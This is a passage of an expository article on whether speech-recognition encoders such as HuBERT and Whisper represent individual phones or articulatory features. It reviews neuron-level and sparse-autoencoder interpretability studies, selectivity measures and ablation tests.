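# Phoneme and articulatory-feature units in speech recognition encoders

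## Phones, articulatory features and the units inside a speech encoder

A speech encoder is the part of a speech model that turns audio into vectors, one for each short slice of time. A later stage produces a transcript from those vectors. The best-known encoders are wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM and the encoder half of Whisper. All are neural networks trained on large collections of recordings without labels for individual speech sounds, but a simple classifier can usually determine from a single vector whether the speaker was producing a vowel, a nasal such as [m] or a stop such as [b].

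That leaves open how the encoder represents a sound such as [m]. It could use one number specific to [m], or a combination of numbers for more general features (vibrating vocal folds, air through the nose, closed lips), each of which also occurs in other sounds.

### Phones, phonemes and articulatory features

A phone is a speech sound as somebody pronounces it, and linguists write it in square brackets. A phoneme is a category of sounds that distinguishes words in one language, and linguists write it between slashes. English speakers say the t of "top" with a puff of air, [tʰ], and the t of "stop" without one, [t]. Both belong to the English phoneme /t/, because swapping them never turns one English word into another. In Thai the same swap does change words, so the two sounds are separate phonemes. English spells both sounds with the same letter, so Whisper's training to produce text doesn't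 directly require it to distinguish them in English.

Phones share articulatory features, which are properties of how speakers make them. Some authors call these phonological features. Voicing is vibration of the vocal folds, and nasality is airflow through the nose. Place is where the mouth closes or narrows, and manner is how completely it does so.

| Phone | Voicing | Nasality | Place | Manner |
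| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [p] | voiceless | oral | lips | stop |
| [b] | voiced | oral | lips | stop |
| [t] | voiceless | oral | ridge behind the teeth | stop |
| [d] | voiced | oral | ridge behind the teeth | stop |
| [m] | voiced | nasal | lips | stop |
| [n] | voiced | nasal | ridge behind the teeth | stop |
| [s] | voiceless | oral | ridge behind the teeth | fricative |
| [z] | voiced | oral | ridge behind the teeth | fricative |

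[m] and [n] count as stops here because the mouth is fully closed while air leaves through the nose. [m] differs from [b] only in nasality, and [s] differs from [t] only in manner. Four binary features distinguish all eight phones.

Larger tables do the same for the world's languages. *PanPhon* (Mortensen, Littell and colleagues, 2016) describes 5,395 simple and complex phones by 21 articulatory features, and gives each phone a plus, a minus or a zero for each feature. For example, [p] has a minus for voice and nasal, a plus for labial, and a zero for "distributed". That last feature describes the shape of a constriction made with the tip or blade of the tongue, so it does not apply to a sound made with the lips. The row for [pʰ] differs from that for [p] only in "spread glottis", which marks the puff of air. Because a zero does not fit a yes-or-no label, *Phone Segmentation and Recognition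 through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) splits each articulatory feature into two channels, one for plus and one for minus.

*Generating Feature Vectors from Phonetic Transcriptions in Cross-Linguistic Data Formats* (2024) lists several feature tables besides PanPhon, from DistFeat with roughly 500 sounds to Phonotacticon with about 20,000. They do not all divide articulation in the same way, so what counts as a "place unit" depends on the table. PanPhon has no single entry for place and instead spreads it over labial, coronal, anterior and several features for the body of the tongue. Ji, Patel and Scharenborg (2022), in *Predicting within and across language phoneme recognition performance*, use one place feature with six values (bilabial, labiodental, dental, alveolar, velar, none) and treat "nasal" as a value of manner alongside "stop" and "fricative". For PanPhon, Mortensen and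 colleagues chose plain lists of values because newer, hierarchical schemes do not fit into vectors, and they left out tone, which is not a property of single segments. An encoder that fails to match some column of PanPhon may therefore still be organised by articulation, using different categories.

### One second of audio inside an encoder

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes an encoder that first passes the raw waveform through seven convolution layers, which are banks of learned filters that slide along the signal. For audio recorded at 16,000 samples per second, the layers together turn each window of 400 samples (25 milliseconds) into one vector, called a frame, and the window advances by 320 samples (20 milliseconds) each time. One second of speech fits 49 such windows, so it produces 49 frames. HuBERT and WavLM have the same front end. Whisper starts instead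 from a spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy in 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. Its second convolution layer moves two columns at a time, so it also produces one frame every 20 milliseconds. A phone typically lasts for several frames.

The frames then go through a stack of transformer blocks. The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 has 12 blocks and 768 numbers per frame, and the larger has 24 blocks and 1,024 numbers. Whisper ranges from 4 blocks with 384 numbers (tiny) to 32 blocks with 1,280 (large). Every block has two parts. The first, self-attention, mixes information between frames. The second, the feed-forward part, works on each frame separately. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, write it as

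$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(x W_1^{\top})\, W_2$$

Here $x$ is the frame's vector of $d$ numbers, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weight matrices with $m$ rows and $d$ columns each, and $f$ is a fixed function that the network applies to each number separately, pushing negative values towards zero. In the smaller wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, $d$ is 768 and $m$ is 3,072, so the feed-forward part widens the vector fourfold and then narrows it again. Lin and colleagues adopt an interpretation from research on text models, in which each row of $W_1$ is a pattern that the network compares with the frame, and the matching row of $W_2$ is what the block adds to its output when the pattern matches. Under this interpretation, each of the 3,072 numbers in the middle measures how well one pattern matched, so the wide layer is a natural place to look for phones. Twelve blocks have 36,864 such numbers in total.

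After a few self-attention blocks, the vector for a frame can include information from the entire recording, not just the frame's own 25 milliseconds of sound. A unit that becomes active during [m] might therefore be responding to the vowel before it or to the word that contains it.

The four models differ in their training tasks. Baevski and colleagues hid about half of the frames from the transformer and trained the network to tell the true content of each hidden frame from 100 decoys taken from elsewhere in the same recording. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, first sorted all frames into clusters by how they sound, then trained the network to predict the clusters of hidden frames. They used 100 clusters in the first round and 500 in the second, when they clustered the first-round model's vectors instead. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *WavLM*, kept that task but mixed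 noise or a second voice into some of the inputs, so the network had to predict the clusters of the original speech. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper to produce transcripts directly, using 680,000 hours of audio, of which 117,000 hours cover 96 languages other than English.

None of these training goals explicitly uses phones. HuBERT's comes closest, because even crude clusters of audio frames partly match phonetic categories. Whisper learns to predict written text, and English spelling is a loose guide to pronunciation.

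Of the four, only Whisper can transcribe speech without further training, because it includes a decoder, a second network that writes text from the encoder's vectors. The other three produce only vectors until somebody adds an output layer and fine-tunes the model on transcribed speech. The usual method is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training procedure that needs a transcript but no timestamps. The output layer may predict letters or phonemes. For TIMIT, a five-hour English corpus with detailed phoneme labels, Baevski and colleagues used 39 phoneme classes. A plain HuBERT produces no transcript, so an experimenter who wants to measure how much removing a unit worsens transcription has to fine-tune the model or train a recogniser on top of it first. The result then depends partly on that extra training.

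### Four kinds of unit

Researchers have looked for phones in four kinds of places, and results about one kind do not necessarily apply to another. "Unit" is the general term for all four.

A neuron is one of the $m$ numbers in the wide middle of a feed-forward part. An embedding dimension is one of the $d$ numbers in the vector that a whole layer outputs for a frame. A direction is a weighted sum of all $d$ output numbers, $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d$. The usual way to find one is a difference of means, which subtracts the average vector of all phones that lack some property from the average vector of all phones that have it. In this way Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, obtain a voicing direction from [d] and [t] that turns [p] into [b]. A dictionary feature comes from an additional network, the sparse autoencoder.

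An embedding dimension is a direction whose weights are all zero except one, so a search through single dimensions covers only 768 of an unlimited number of candidates. A phone has a reason to line up with a single neuron, because the function $f$ acts on each neuron separately, and blending the neurons with one another (rotating them) would change what the network computes. The reason is weaker for embedding dimensions. A layer's output vector mostly feeds into further weighted sums, so a rotated copy would do nearly the same job if the later weights were rotated to match. It is therefore somewhat more surprising to find a phone that lines up with a single embedding dimension than one that lines up with a single neuron.

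### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The standard explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more properties than they have dimensions by giving the properties overlapping directions (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026).

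For example, a layer with two dimensions can represent three phones, with [m] as the vector (0.87, 0.5), [s] as (−0.87, 0.5) and [a] as (0, −1). The second dimension is 0.5 for both [m] and [s], so on its own it looks like a unit that responds to two unrelated phones. But projecting onto the direction (0.87, 0.5) gives 1 for [m] and −0.5 for each of the others. Fitting three phones into two dimensions causes some crosstalk, but this does little harm as long as only one phone occurs at a time, which is mostly the case.

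An encoder would hardly need superposition to represent phones alone, since 39 classes of English phonemes fit comfortably into 768 dimensions. But the same vector can also carry the speaker's voice, the pitch, background noise and the neighbouring phones, and the full list of features may well be longer than 768. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and in speech there is another possible explanation for units that respond to several phones. A neuron that fires for [m] and [n] may represent nasality, which the two phones share, rather than a mixture of two separate things. Whether a unit mixes unrelated phones or represents an articulatory feature depends on which phones it responds to.

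A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a layer's vector and rewrites it as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, who trained SAEs on Whisper and HuBERT, give its two steps, which in slightly different letters are

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

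- $x$ is the layer's vector for one frame, with $d$ numbers.
- $z$ is the list of activations, one for each of the $m$ dictionary features. This $m$ is the size of the dictionary (not the width of the feed-forward part) and is much larger than $d$. Almost all entries of $z$ are zero.
- $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a table of weights with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of $m$ constants.
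- $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the values to zero, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest.
- $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a table with $d$ rows and $m$ columns, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a list of $d$ constants, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$.

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the layer, and the matching entry of $z$ is the amount of it that the frame contains. Training makes the reconstruction error small while it keeps $z$ sparse:

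$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

where $S(z)$ is a penalty that grows with the activity in $z$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Aparin and colleagues could drop the penalty, because their $\sigma$ limits the number of active entries directly. Their dictionaries have 6,144 entries for layers of 768 numbers, with about 50 entries active per frame.

This loss does not refer to phones, so if a dictionary feature turns out to track [m], that is an empirical finding. But the number of dictionary features per phone depends partly on the dictionary size the experimenter chose. A larger dictionary can have one feature for [m] after vowels and another for [m] at the start of words, where a smaller one might have a single feature for both. Counts from two SAEs of different sizes are therefore not comparable without further work, and neither is a count of neurons.

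### Three tests of a claimed phone unit

Any test requires knowing which frames are [m]. Researchers mostly get this from forced alignment, in which a program takes a recording and its transcript, looks up each word's pronunciation, and finds the most probable start and end of every phone. Aparin and colleagues used the Montreal Forced Aligner, a freely available program that does this.

The labels have two weaknesses. The pronouncing dictionary gives the expected sound, which is not always the one the speaker produced, so frames labelled [t] may contain [t], [tʰ] or something weaker. Many results about "phones" are therefore, strictly speaking, about phonemes. Sounds also overlap at their boundaries. Speakers open the passage to the nose before they close their lips for an [m], so the end of the preceding vowel is already nasal. A unit that tracks nasality accurately will start early, and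 those frames will count as false alarms when compared with the alignment.

Selectivity is how much more a unit responds to one phone or class than to the others. Precision and recall measure different aspects of it, since a unit can be active mostly during [m] and still be silent during most [m]s. Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, of which 300 are [m], and a unit is active on 200 frames, of which 100 are [m]. The unit's precision, the share of its active frames that are [m], is 100 out of 200, or 50%. That is about 17 times the 3% expected from a unit firing at random. Its recall, the share of [m] frames on which it is active, is 100 out of 300, or a third. The unit is silent on the other 200 [m] frames, so anything that represents the phone there must be elsewhere in the encoder.

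Aparin and colleagues label a dictionary feature with a phone when that phone fills more than half of the frames on which the feature is active. If one more of the 200 frames in the example were [m], the unit would be labelled an "[m] feature". This overrates the unit, because the rule ignores the two thirds of [m] frames that it misses. The rule also ignores what the other half of the active frames contain. If they are all [n], the unit has a precision of 50% for [m] and 100% for nasality, so nasality describes it better.

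Lin and colleagues work in the opposite direction, starting from the phone's frames. They count a neuron as active on a frame if its absolute value ranks in the top 1% of its layer, and they assign it to a phone if it is active on more than 1% of that phone's frames. If the unit in the example were a neuron active in this sense, it would easily pass. So would a neuron active on 2% of [m] frames, or one active all the time, so they later remove neurons shared between classes of phones. A unit can count as an "[m] unit" under one rule but not the other.

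Even perfect selectivity is only a correlation, since the encoder might compute an [m] signal and never use it. Evidence from probes has the same weakness. Probes are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's vectors to see what information the vectors contain. Ji and colleagues trained linear probes on single frames of TIMIT and scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. For place of articulation, HuBERT's vectors reached 0.840, against 0.376 for a conventional summary of the sound spectrum (MFCC). This shows that HuBERT's vectors contain the information, but not how few of their 768 dimensions would be enough, because a linear probe weighs all of them together.

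Only the tests of sufficiency and necessity intervene in the model. A set of units is sufficient if the model can do the task with those units alone, and necessary if the model fails without them. Aparin and colleagues test sufficiency by setting all dictionary features to zero except the $k$ most useful ones, and necessity by removing only those $k$. Lin and colleagues do something similar with neurons, either pruning the network down to the neurons they have identified or erasing those neurons by setting their rows in $W_2$ to zero.

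A unit can be sufficient for identifying a phone without being necessary, as when the encoder stores "this is [m]" in two separate units. A unit can also be necessary without being specific to [m]. If a neuron regulates the overall scale of the vectors, removing it would wreck the recognition of [m] and of everything else. A removal experiment is therefore convincing only if the damage is concentrated on the target. Lin and colleagues found this pattern for speakers rather than phones. In a model fine-tuned to identify speakers, erasing the neurons specific to female voices raised the error rate by 18.58 points for women and by 4.1 points for men.

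The method used to remove a unit also affects the result. Setting the unit to zero can produce vectors that never occur in normal operation, and part of the damage may come from these unusual vectors rather than from lost information. Setting the unit to its average value is less disruptive. Pruning followed by retraining, as in the work of Lin and colleagues on HuBERT-type models, can instead understate the damage, because the remaining neurons can learn what they previously lacked. A good result then shows that the chosen neurons were a good starting point for retraining, but not that they were sufficient on their own.

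### Phone error rate and word error rate

The damage has to be measured in something, and for recognisers it is the edit distance between the output and the correct transcript. With $S$ substitutions, $D$ deletions and $I$ insertions against a reference of $N$ phones, the phone error rate (PER) is

$$\mathrm{PER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

If the speaker says "mat", [m æ t], and the recogniser returns [b æ t s], it has made one substitution and one insertion for three spoken phones, so the PER is 67%. The word error rate (WER) is calculated the same way, but over words instead of phones.

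On TIMIT, Ji and colleagues measured a PER of 10.2% for a recogniser using HuBERT's vectors and 24.9% for one using MFCCs. Substitutions account for most of the gap (5.5% against 14.8%). Across the four kinds of input they compared, better probe scores for articulatory features went with lower PER, with a correlation of magnitude 0.949. Four points are few, but the direction is what we would expect if recognisers use articulatory information.

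PER is a much better measure than WER for questions about phone units. It can be broken down by phone, and the substitutions suggest which feature was lost: nasality if [b] replaces [m], place if [n] replaces [m]. With WER, one wrong phone can make a whole word count as wrong. A word can also count as correct when the encoder has lost one of its phones, because Whisper's decoder can use its knowledge of English text to guess the word from context. WER also counts differences in spelling and formatting. Radford and colleagues found that standardising these lowered WER by up to 50 percent on several datasets. Without this standardisation, an ablation that made Whisper write contractions differently would look harmful.

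### Two hypotheses

Experiments on speech encoders bear on two accounts of how an encoder might represent [m]. In the first, each phone has its own unit or small set of units. In the second, the encoder has units for articulatory features such as voicing, nasality and lip closure, and it represents [m] by activating these three together, without a unit specific to [m].

If an encoder has one unit per phone, the number of units grows with the number of phones, removing the [m] unit impairs recognition of [m] but not [n], and a phone absent from training has no unit. If it has shared articulatory units instead, a couple of dozen could serve every language, removing the nasality unit should turn [m] into [b] and [n] into [d], and an unfamiliar phone can be represented by combining familiar units.

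Finding a direction for [m] does not show whether an encoder uses phone units or articulatory units. Of the eight phones in the table, only [m] is voiced, nasal and made with the lips, so adding the articulatory units for those three features gives a direction for [m]. Similarly, adding the phone units for [m] and [n] gives a direction for nasality among these phones. Comparing differences between phones can distinguish the two kinds of code. With shared articulatory units, the difference between [d] and [t] is the same as the difference between [b] and [p], whereas the two differences would be unrelated if every phone had its own independent unit. An encoder could also use phone units in some layers and articulatory units in others.

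## Single units that respond to phones: a 2015 acoustic model and Whisper tiny

The most direct way to find out whether an encoder has a unit for [m] is to record which sounds activate each unit. Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani did this in *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories* (2015), using a measure from brain research on a small network they had trained to recognise phonemes. In 2023, Ellena Reid did it by ear for the smallest version of Whisper, which was trained with transcripts but no phoneme labels.

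### A selectivity index from brain recordings

The measure comes from *Phonetic Feature Encoding in Human Superior Temporal Gyrus* (Mesgarani, Cheung and colleagues, 2014). Six people with electrode grids on the surface of the brain, implanted as part of their assessment for epilepsy surgery, listened to 500 English sentences from 400 speakers. Most of the electrodes that responded to speech lay over the superior temporal gyrus, a ridge on the side of the brain that is important for hearing speech sounds.

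For an electrode $u$ and a phoneme $p$, the phoneme selectivity index (PSI) is the number of other phonemes that the electrode's response distinguishes from $p$:

$$\mathrm{PSI}_u(p) = \#\{\,q \neq p : \text{the responses of } u \text{ to } p \text{ and to } q \text{ differ at } P < 0.01\,\}$$

Mesgarani and colleagues used 33 phonemes, so the PSI runs from 0 to 32. An electrode that responded only to /m/ would score 32 for /m/. An electrode that responded equally to the six plosives (/p/, /t/, /k/, /b/, /d/, /g/) and to nothing else would score 27 for each, because its response to one plosive would not differ from its response to the other five. A high PSI for /t/ therefore does not prove that a unit is specific to /t/, which can only be judged from the scores for all the phonemes together.

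Most electrodes responded to groups of phonemes. One responded to all six plosives, another to /s/, /ʃ/ (the "sh" sound) and /z/, and another to the three English nasals. When the researchers grouped the electrodes by similarity, the main divisions matched manner of articulation, and the finer ones matched place. Some plosive electrodes also responded differently to voiced and voiceless sounds.

An electrode on the brain's surface picks up many nerve cells at once, so it could respond to a group of phonemes even if each cell below it responded to just one. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* reports recordings from 685 individual cells at nine sites in the same region. Each site had one dominant speech feature, but a substantial share of its cells encoded something else. An experimenter can read every node of an artificial network separately,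 which avoids this problem.

### The 2015 network

Nagamine and colleagues' network was tiny by current standards. Mesgarani describes it in *Reverse-engineering the cortical processing of speech*, a set of lecture slides with excerpts from the paper. The input was 11 consecutive frames of a spectrogram, about a tenth of a second of sound, plus their rates of change. The network had five hidden layers of 256 nodes each and an output layer with 41 nodes for the phoneme classes. The training data were clean recordings from the Wall Street Journal corpus of read English. Each hidden node passed its weighted sum through a sigmoid, which squeezes any number to between 0 and 1. Because the sigmoid acts on each node separately, these nodes are comparable to the neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers.

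The researchers computed PSI scores for every node and clustered the nodes by them, as in the brain study. Many nodes responded selectively to articulatory classes. In Mesgarani's examples, one node responded to the sounds that begin with a complete closure of the mouth (/p/, /b/, /t/, /d/, /k/, /g/ and the first sounds of "chip" and "jam"). A second responded only to the voiceless sounds in that list. A third responded to /p/, /b/, /m/, /f/ and /v/, which differ in manner of articulation but all involve the lips. Nagamine and colleagues reported that this selectivity for manner and place was present from the first hidden layer and became more explicit in deeper layers.

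Nodes that shared a class still differed in what they responded to. The researchers took the nodes with a PSI of at least 25 for /t/ and clustered the individual /t/s in the recordings by how those nodes responded. They compared two clusters from the first hidden layer, one of which consisted mostly of /t/s that followed a sibilant such as /s/. Node 83 responded to these /t/s and to the sibilant before them. Nodes 135 and 65 responded only to the /t/ in these sequences, though node 135 was also selective for other high-frequency stops and node 65 for sounds like "sh" and "ch".

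This looks like the difference between the [t] of "stop" and the [tʰ] of "top", which share one phoneme label. But the input window is long enough to contain part of the /s/ as well as the /t/, so a node could also separate the two cases by detecting the /s/, without representing the puff of air in [tʰ]. Either way, the network used several nodes for one phoneme, and none of these three responded only to it.

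### Deeper layers and the role of phoneme labels

Räsänen, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2016), in *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks*, trained a similar five-layer network on TIMIT and confirmed that deeper layers separate phones better. Their measures included the F-ratio, which compares how much a layer's activations vary between phones with how much they vary within one phone, and the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each frame using the labels of the frames most similar to it. Phone accuracy improved by at most 11% through the layers, and the activations became less sensitive to the speaker's gender.

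Räsänen and colleagues also measured mutual information, the number of bits that a single node's activation provides about which phone is being spoken. By this measure, the trend was the opposite, with fewer highly informative nodes in deeper layers. The researchers conclude that deep layers encode phones in a distributed way, with the same nodes helping to encode several phones, and they warn against treating a selective node as a representation of a category.

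Mutual information is a poor way to tell a distributed code from a specialised one, although the warning itself is sensible. If 39 phones are equally common, a node that perfectly separates half of them from the other half provides about 1 bit, while a node that perfectly detects [m] and ignores everything else provides only 0.17 bits, because it is inactive nearly all the time. A layer of ideal single-phone detectors would therefore score lower than a layer of voicing detectors. The drop that Räsänen and colleagues found could mean either that information spread over more nodes or that each node responded to fewer phones.

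The layers as a whole pull similar phones apart. In Mesgarani's slides, examples of /p/, /t/ and /k/ that lie close together in the first layer are clearly separate by the fifth. In *Understanding the Representation and Computation of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Nagamine and Mesgarani (2017) describe the network as selectively warping the representation space, stretching it where phoneme categories need separating.

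An obvious explanation for this is that the network was trained to identify phonemes. To test how much the result depended on that training, Räsänen and colleagues trained other networks to reconstruct the same speech without labels. In one of these, with 256 nodes in every layer, the nearest-neighbour classifier identified 64.0% of phones from the first layer and 64.6% from the fifth. Among the alternative designs, the largest improvement over the raw spectrogram was 2.7%. So a network can learn to compress speech without organising it by phone.

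That result does not carry over directly to wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT, which also train without phone labels. Learning which sounds usually follow others helps a model fill in hidden frames from their surroundings, but it doesn't help a model copy a visible tenth of a second. Still, the result shows that training on speech does not automatically produce phone units, which makes the experiments of Lin and colleagues on a HuBERT-type model more informative.

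The articulatory grouping also appears in French. Pellegrini and Mouysset (2016), in *Inferring phonemic classes from CNN activation maps using clustering techniques*, trained a convolutional network to recognise 33 French phones and then clustered its activations, using an algorithm to set the number of clusters, which came to seven. One cluster contained 92% of the nasal consonant samples, another 81.3% of the samples of four fricatives, and a third 68% of the plosive samples, while /R/ and /l/ were scattered over several clusters. Because they clustered whole patterns of activation, this is evidence about the layers and not about single nodes. They also used only samples that the network had classified correctly, which probably makes the clusters look tidier than they are.

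### Listening to the neurons of Whisper tiny

Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, had no phone labels and used none. Whisper tiny has 39 million parameters and four encoder blocks, and each block's feed-forward part has 1,536 neurons. The method, usually called top-activating examples, works like this:

1. Run 10,000 audio clips of two seconds each through the encoder, and record one neuron's value at every frame. A clip lasts for 100 frames, so this gives about a million values.
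2. Find the clips in which the neuron reaches its highest values.
3. In each of those clips, amplify the audio around the frame where the neuron peaks, so that this moment stands out from the rest.
4. Listen to the clips and write down the sound they have in common.

Reid published the result for the first 50 neurons of the third block. That makes it a better sample than a gallery of favourites would be, although it covers only about 3% of one block. The labels fall into these groups:

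| What Reid heard | Neurons | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One consonant | 18 | m, n, p (twice), d, g, c/q, q, s, th (twice), ch, l (twice), r, w (three times) |
| Several consonants | 2 | j/ch/sh, b/d |
| One or more vowels | 11 | i (twice), I (three times), a, e/a, e/i, u/A, A/E/I, "vowels" |
| A sequence or short word | 6 | is, the, st, air, or/all, eer |
| Noise or a microphone | 3 | noise (twice), microphone turning on |
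| No label | 10 | |

Of the 50 neurons, 37 have a speech sound as their label, and about half of those have a single consonant. Several consonants have more than one neuron. Three neurons have the label "w", and if the other neurons in the block are like the first 50, around 90 of them would have it too. That is a rough extrapolation, but it doesn't fit the idea that each phone has exactly one neuron.

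The labels are letters, not phonetic symbols, so some are hard to interpret. "Q" and "c/q" are both presumably [k]. "Th" could be the voiceless sound in "thin" or the voiced one in "this". *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, which Reid posted on the LessWrong forum as EllenaR (2023), labels neuron 16 with a lowercase L, but the other version of the table has a capital I, so it is unclear whether that neuron responds to a consonant or a vowel.

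In a comment on the same forum, EllenaR reported finding no recognisable sounds in the first two blocks and guessed that their neurons respond to frequency patterns instead. But the first layer of the 2015 network was already selective. The difference may come from the methods, since a statistical index can detect a preference for nasals that is too blurred for a listener to notice in a few clips.

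### Why neurons and not coordinates of the residual stream

Reid used a different method for the residual stream, the vector of 384 numbers that each block receives, adds to and passes on. He did not expect single coordinates of this vector to correspond to sounds, because the residual stream has no privileged basis: nothing in the architecture favours one set of axes over another.

If we rotate every residual vector $x$ by a matrix $R$ and replace the weights $W_1$ that read from it with $W_1R^{\top}$, the next layer computes $W_1R^{\top}Rx = W_1x$, as before.

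The same trick fails for neurons because of the function $f$. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1) and $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero, the output is (1, 0), and rotating it by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the inputs first gives (1.41, 0), which $f$ leaves unchanged. The two results differ, so adjusting the later weights cannot in general undo the rotation.

By this argument, sounds need not align with residual coordinates, but they still could. Sadov, in *Feature Discovery in Audio Models* (2024), points out that some common training algorithms treat each coordinate separately and can create preferred axes anyway. According to the documentation for Sadov's code, *FREUD*, single coordinates of the residual stream in Whisper tiny do not correspond to anything a person can recognise. The documentation mentions two with curious patterns, one of which alternates between high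 and low about every 0.7 seconds.

Reid interpreted the stream by training sparse autoencoders on it and applying the same listening procedure to the dictionary features. The fourth block's features included ones labeled "r", "n" and "p". The third block's included one for "l", one for the vowel in "time" and "try", and one for "an", "in" and "on". This last feature may respond to [n] after a vowel.

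### Sadov's replication and the negative activations

Sadov repeated the neuron analysis with recordings from LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobooks, and built a tool that shows where on a spectrogram a chosen neuron is active. *FREUD* reports that the strongest activations of the first 50 neurons match Reid's table. Sadov had that table to hand while checking, so this is weaker confirmation than independent labels from a second listener would be. In the documentation, Sadov suggests that neuron 38, which Reid heard as a microphone turning on, might instead mark the start of an exclamation.

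Reid and Sadov also examined clips that produced weaker activation. When Reid sorted clips by ranges of activation, neuron 1 responded to "sh", "ch" and "j" at different strengths, and neuron 3 to "c" and "g". Reid calls these neurons polysemantic. Sadov heard "sh", "tr", "s", "ch" and "dr" at the lower activation levels of neuron 1, and proposed that the neuron represents "j", with weaker activation meaning less certainty. Articulation could also explain the responses without either neuron mixing unrelated sounds. "Sh", "ch" and "j" are all made just behind the ridge where speakers make [t] and [s], so neuron 1 may represent that place. If the "c" of neuron 3 is [k], it differs from [g] only in voicing.

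Sadov thought another finding counted against a simple code. Neuron 0's most negative values also fell on "m" sounds. If the neuron measured how much [m] a frame contains, those values should mark frames that are clearly not [m]. For neuron 1, negative values often came just before and just after a strong positive peak.

The shape of Whisper's $f$, a function called GELU, probably explains both observations. GELU multiplies its input by the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below that input. An input of 3 gives almost exactly 3, an input of −0.75 gives −0.17, and an input of −3 gives −0.004. The output never goes below about −0.17, and it approaches zero when the input is strongly negative. As the input rises from −3 to 3 at the start of an [m] and falls again at the end, the output dips to −0.17 both times. The lowest outputs therefore occur on frames that partly resemble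 [m], such as its edges, while frames that are nothing like [m] give values near zero. Sadov reports values between −0.17 and −0.15 on either side of the peaks, which is near this minimum. Finding out what a neuron's negative inputs mean would require recording them before GELU is applied.

Sadov then trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Whisper tiny and large-v3, the biggest Whisper model. For tiny, a dictionary of 200 entries, fewer than the 384 dimensions of the vector it describes, mostly produced features for combinations of similar sounds, although one was labeled "m" and another "i". A larger dictionary for tiny contained features for "w", "m", "r", "a" and "p/b", along with many entries that never activated. In large-v3, Sadov found features for "s", "t/d", "you" and "I". Since [p] and [b] differ only in voicing, as do [t] and [d], a feature that covers either pair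 represents place and manner of articulation regardless of voicing, rather than a single phone or a single articulatory feature.

### What top-activating clips leave open

The twenty clips for each neuron show only its strongest responses, twenty frames out of a million. If 3% of the frames are [m], all twenty could be [m] even if the neuron does not respond to the other 29,980 [m] frames. The neuron could also respond at medium strength to thousands of frames of [n] or [b]. The method therefore estimates precision only at the top of the neuron's range and does not measure recall. Reid's check at lower activations helps with precision, but only for two neurons. Lin and colleagues and Aparin and colleagues avoid the problem because their counts are not limited to a unit's strongest responses.

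Those studies also replace the listener's judgement with labels from forced alignment. Somebody who plays a set of speech clips and looks for a common sound will often find one, and neither Reid nor Sadov measured how often this happens with neurons that haven't learned to detect a speech sound. Random frames would be too easy a baseline, since they rarely share a phone. An encoder with random weights would be better, because its neurons still respond to some frequencies more than others and may well respond most to clips full of [s]. Forced alignment doesn't provide this baseline by itself. The closest thing to it in these studies is the raw spectrogram that Räsänen and colleagues used, which their label-free networks barely beat.

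Amplifying the audio around the peak also assumes that the neuron is responding to the sound at that moment. Reid found some support for this by replacing part of the encoder's output for one clip with its output for silence. Replacing the first second removed only the first two words from the transcript, and replacing half a second in the middle removed three words there. According to EllenaR, about four of the six attention heads in each block, the components that combine information across frames, could be limited to the ten nearest frames on either side without harming transcription. But ten frames last 200 milliseconds, long enough to include the previous phone and the next one. A neuron labeled "st" could therefore be responding to [t] and happen to peak after [s], or be responding to [s] and peak late.

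Position in the word can cause the same kind of mistake. English "th" begins short, frequent words such as "the", "this" and "that", so a neuron that marks the start of such words could be labelled "th". Whisper does seem to have units for position. One of Sadov's dictionary features is active at word boundaries even without a pause, and *FREUD* lists a neuron that is active before pauses where a comma would go. Averaging over every occurrence of a phone, as Choi, Yeo and colleagues do to obtain their directions, evens out the effects of most neighbouring sounds and positions, but it cannot remove the effects of those that nearly always accompany the phone.

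Clips can only reveal sounds that are in the dataset, so Reid notes that the labels may be biased towards it and suggests generating audio that maximises a neuron's activation instead. This limitation matters a lot for questions about several languages, because a neuron that responds most to a sound missing from English would get either no label or the label of the nearest English sound.

These results show what activates a unit, but not what the model does with it. Sadov explored the second question by scaling two features. In large-v3, turning up a feature for comma pauses by a factor of 100 filled a transcript with commas. In Whisper tiny, setting the scaling factor of a "th" feature to −1 removed "th" from several places in the transcript of a single recording. However, a factor of −1 presumably reverses the feature, whereas zero would remove it, and Sadov doesn't count the other errors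 this caused. The demonstration therefore shows that the feature can affect the spelling of "th", but not that Whisper needs it to recognise the sound.

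## Phone neurons in the feed-forward layers of MelHuBERT

Lin and colleagues used forced alignments to count how often each feed-forward neuron was active during each phone, across every frame of their recordings. They then removed neurons to see what the network got worse at.

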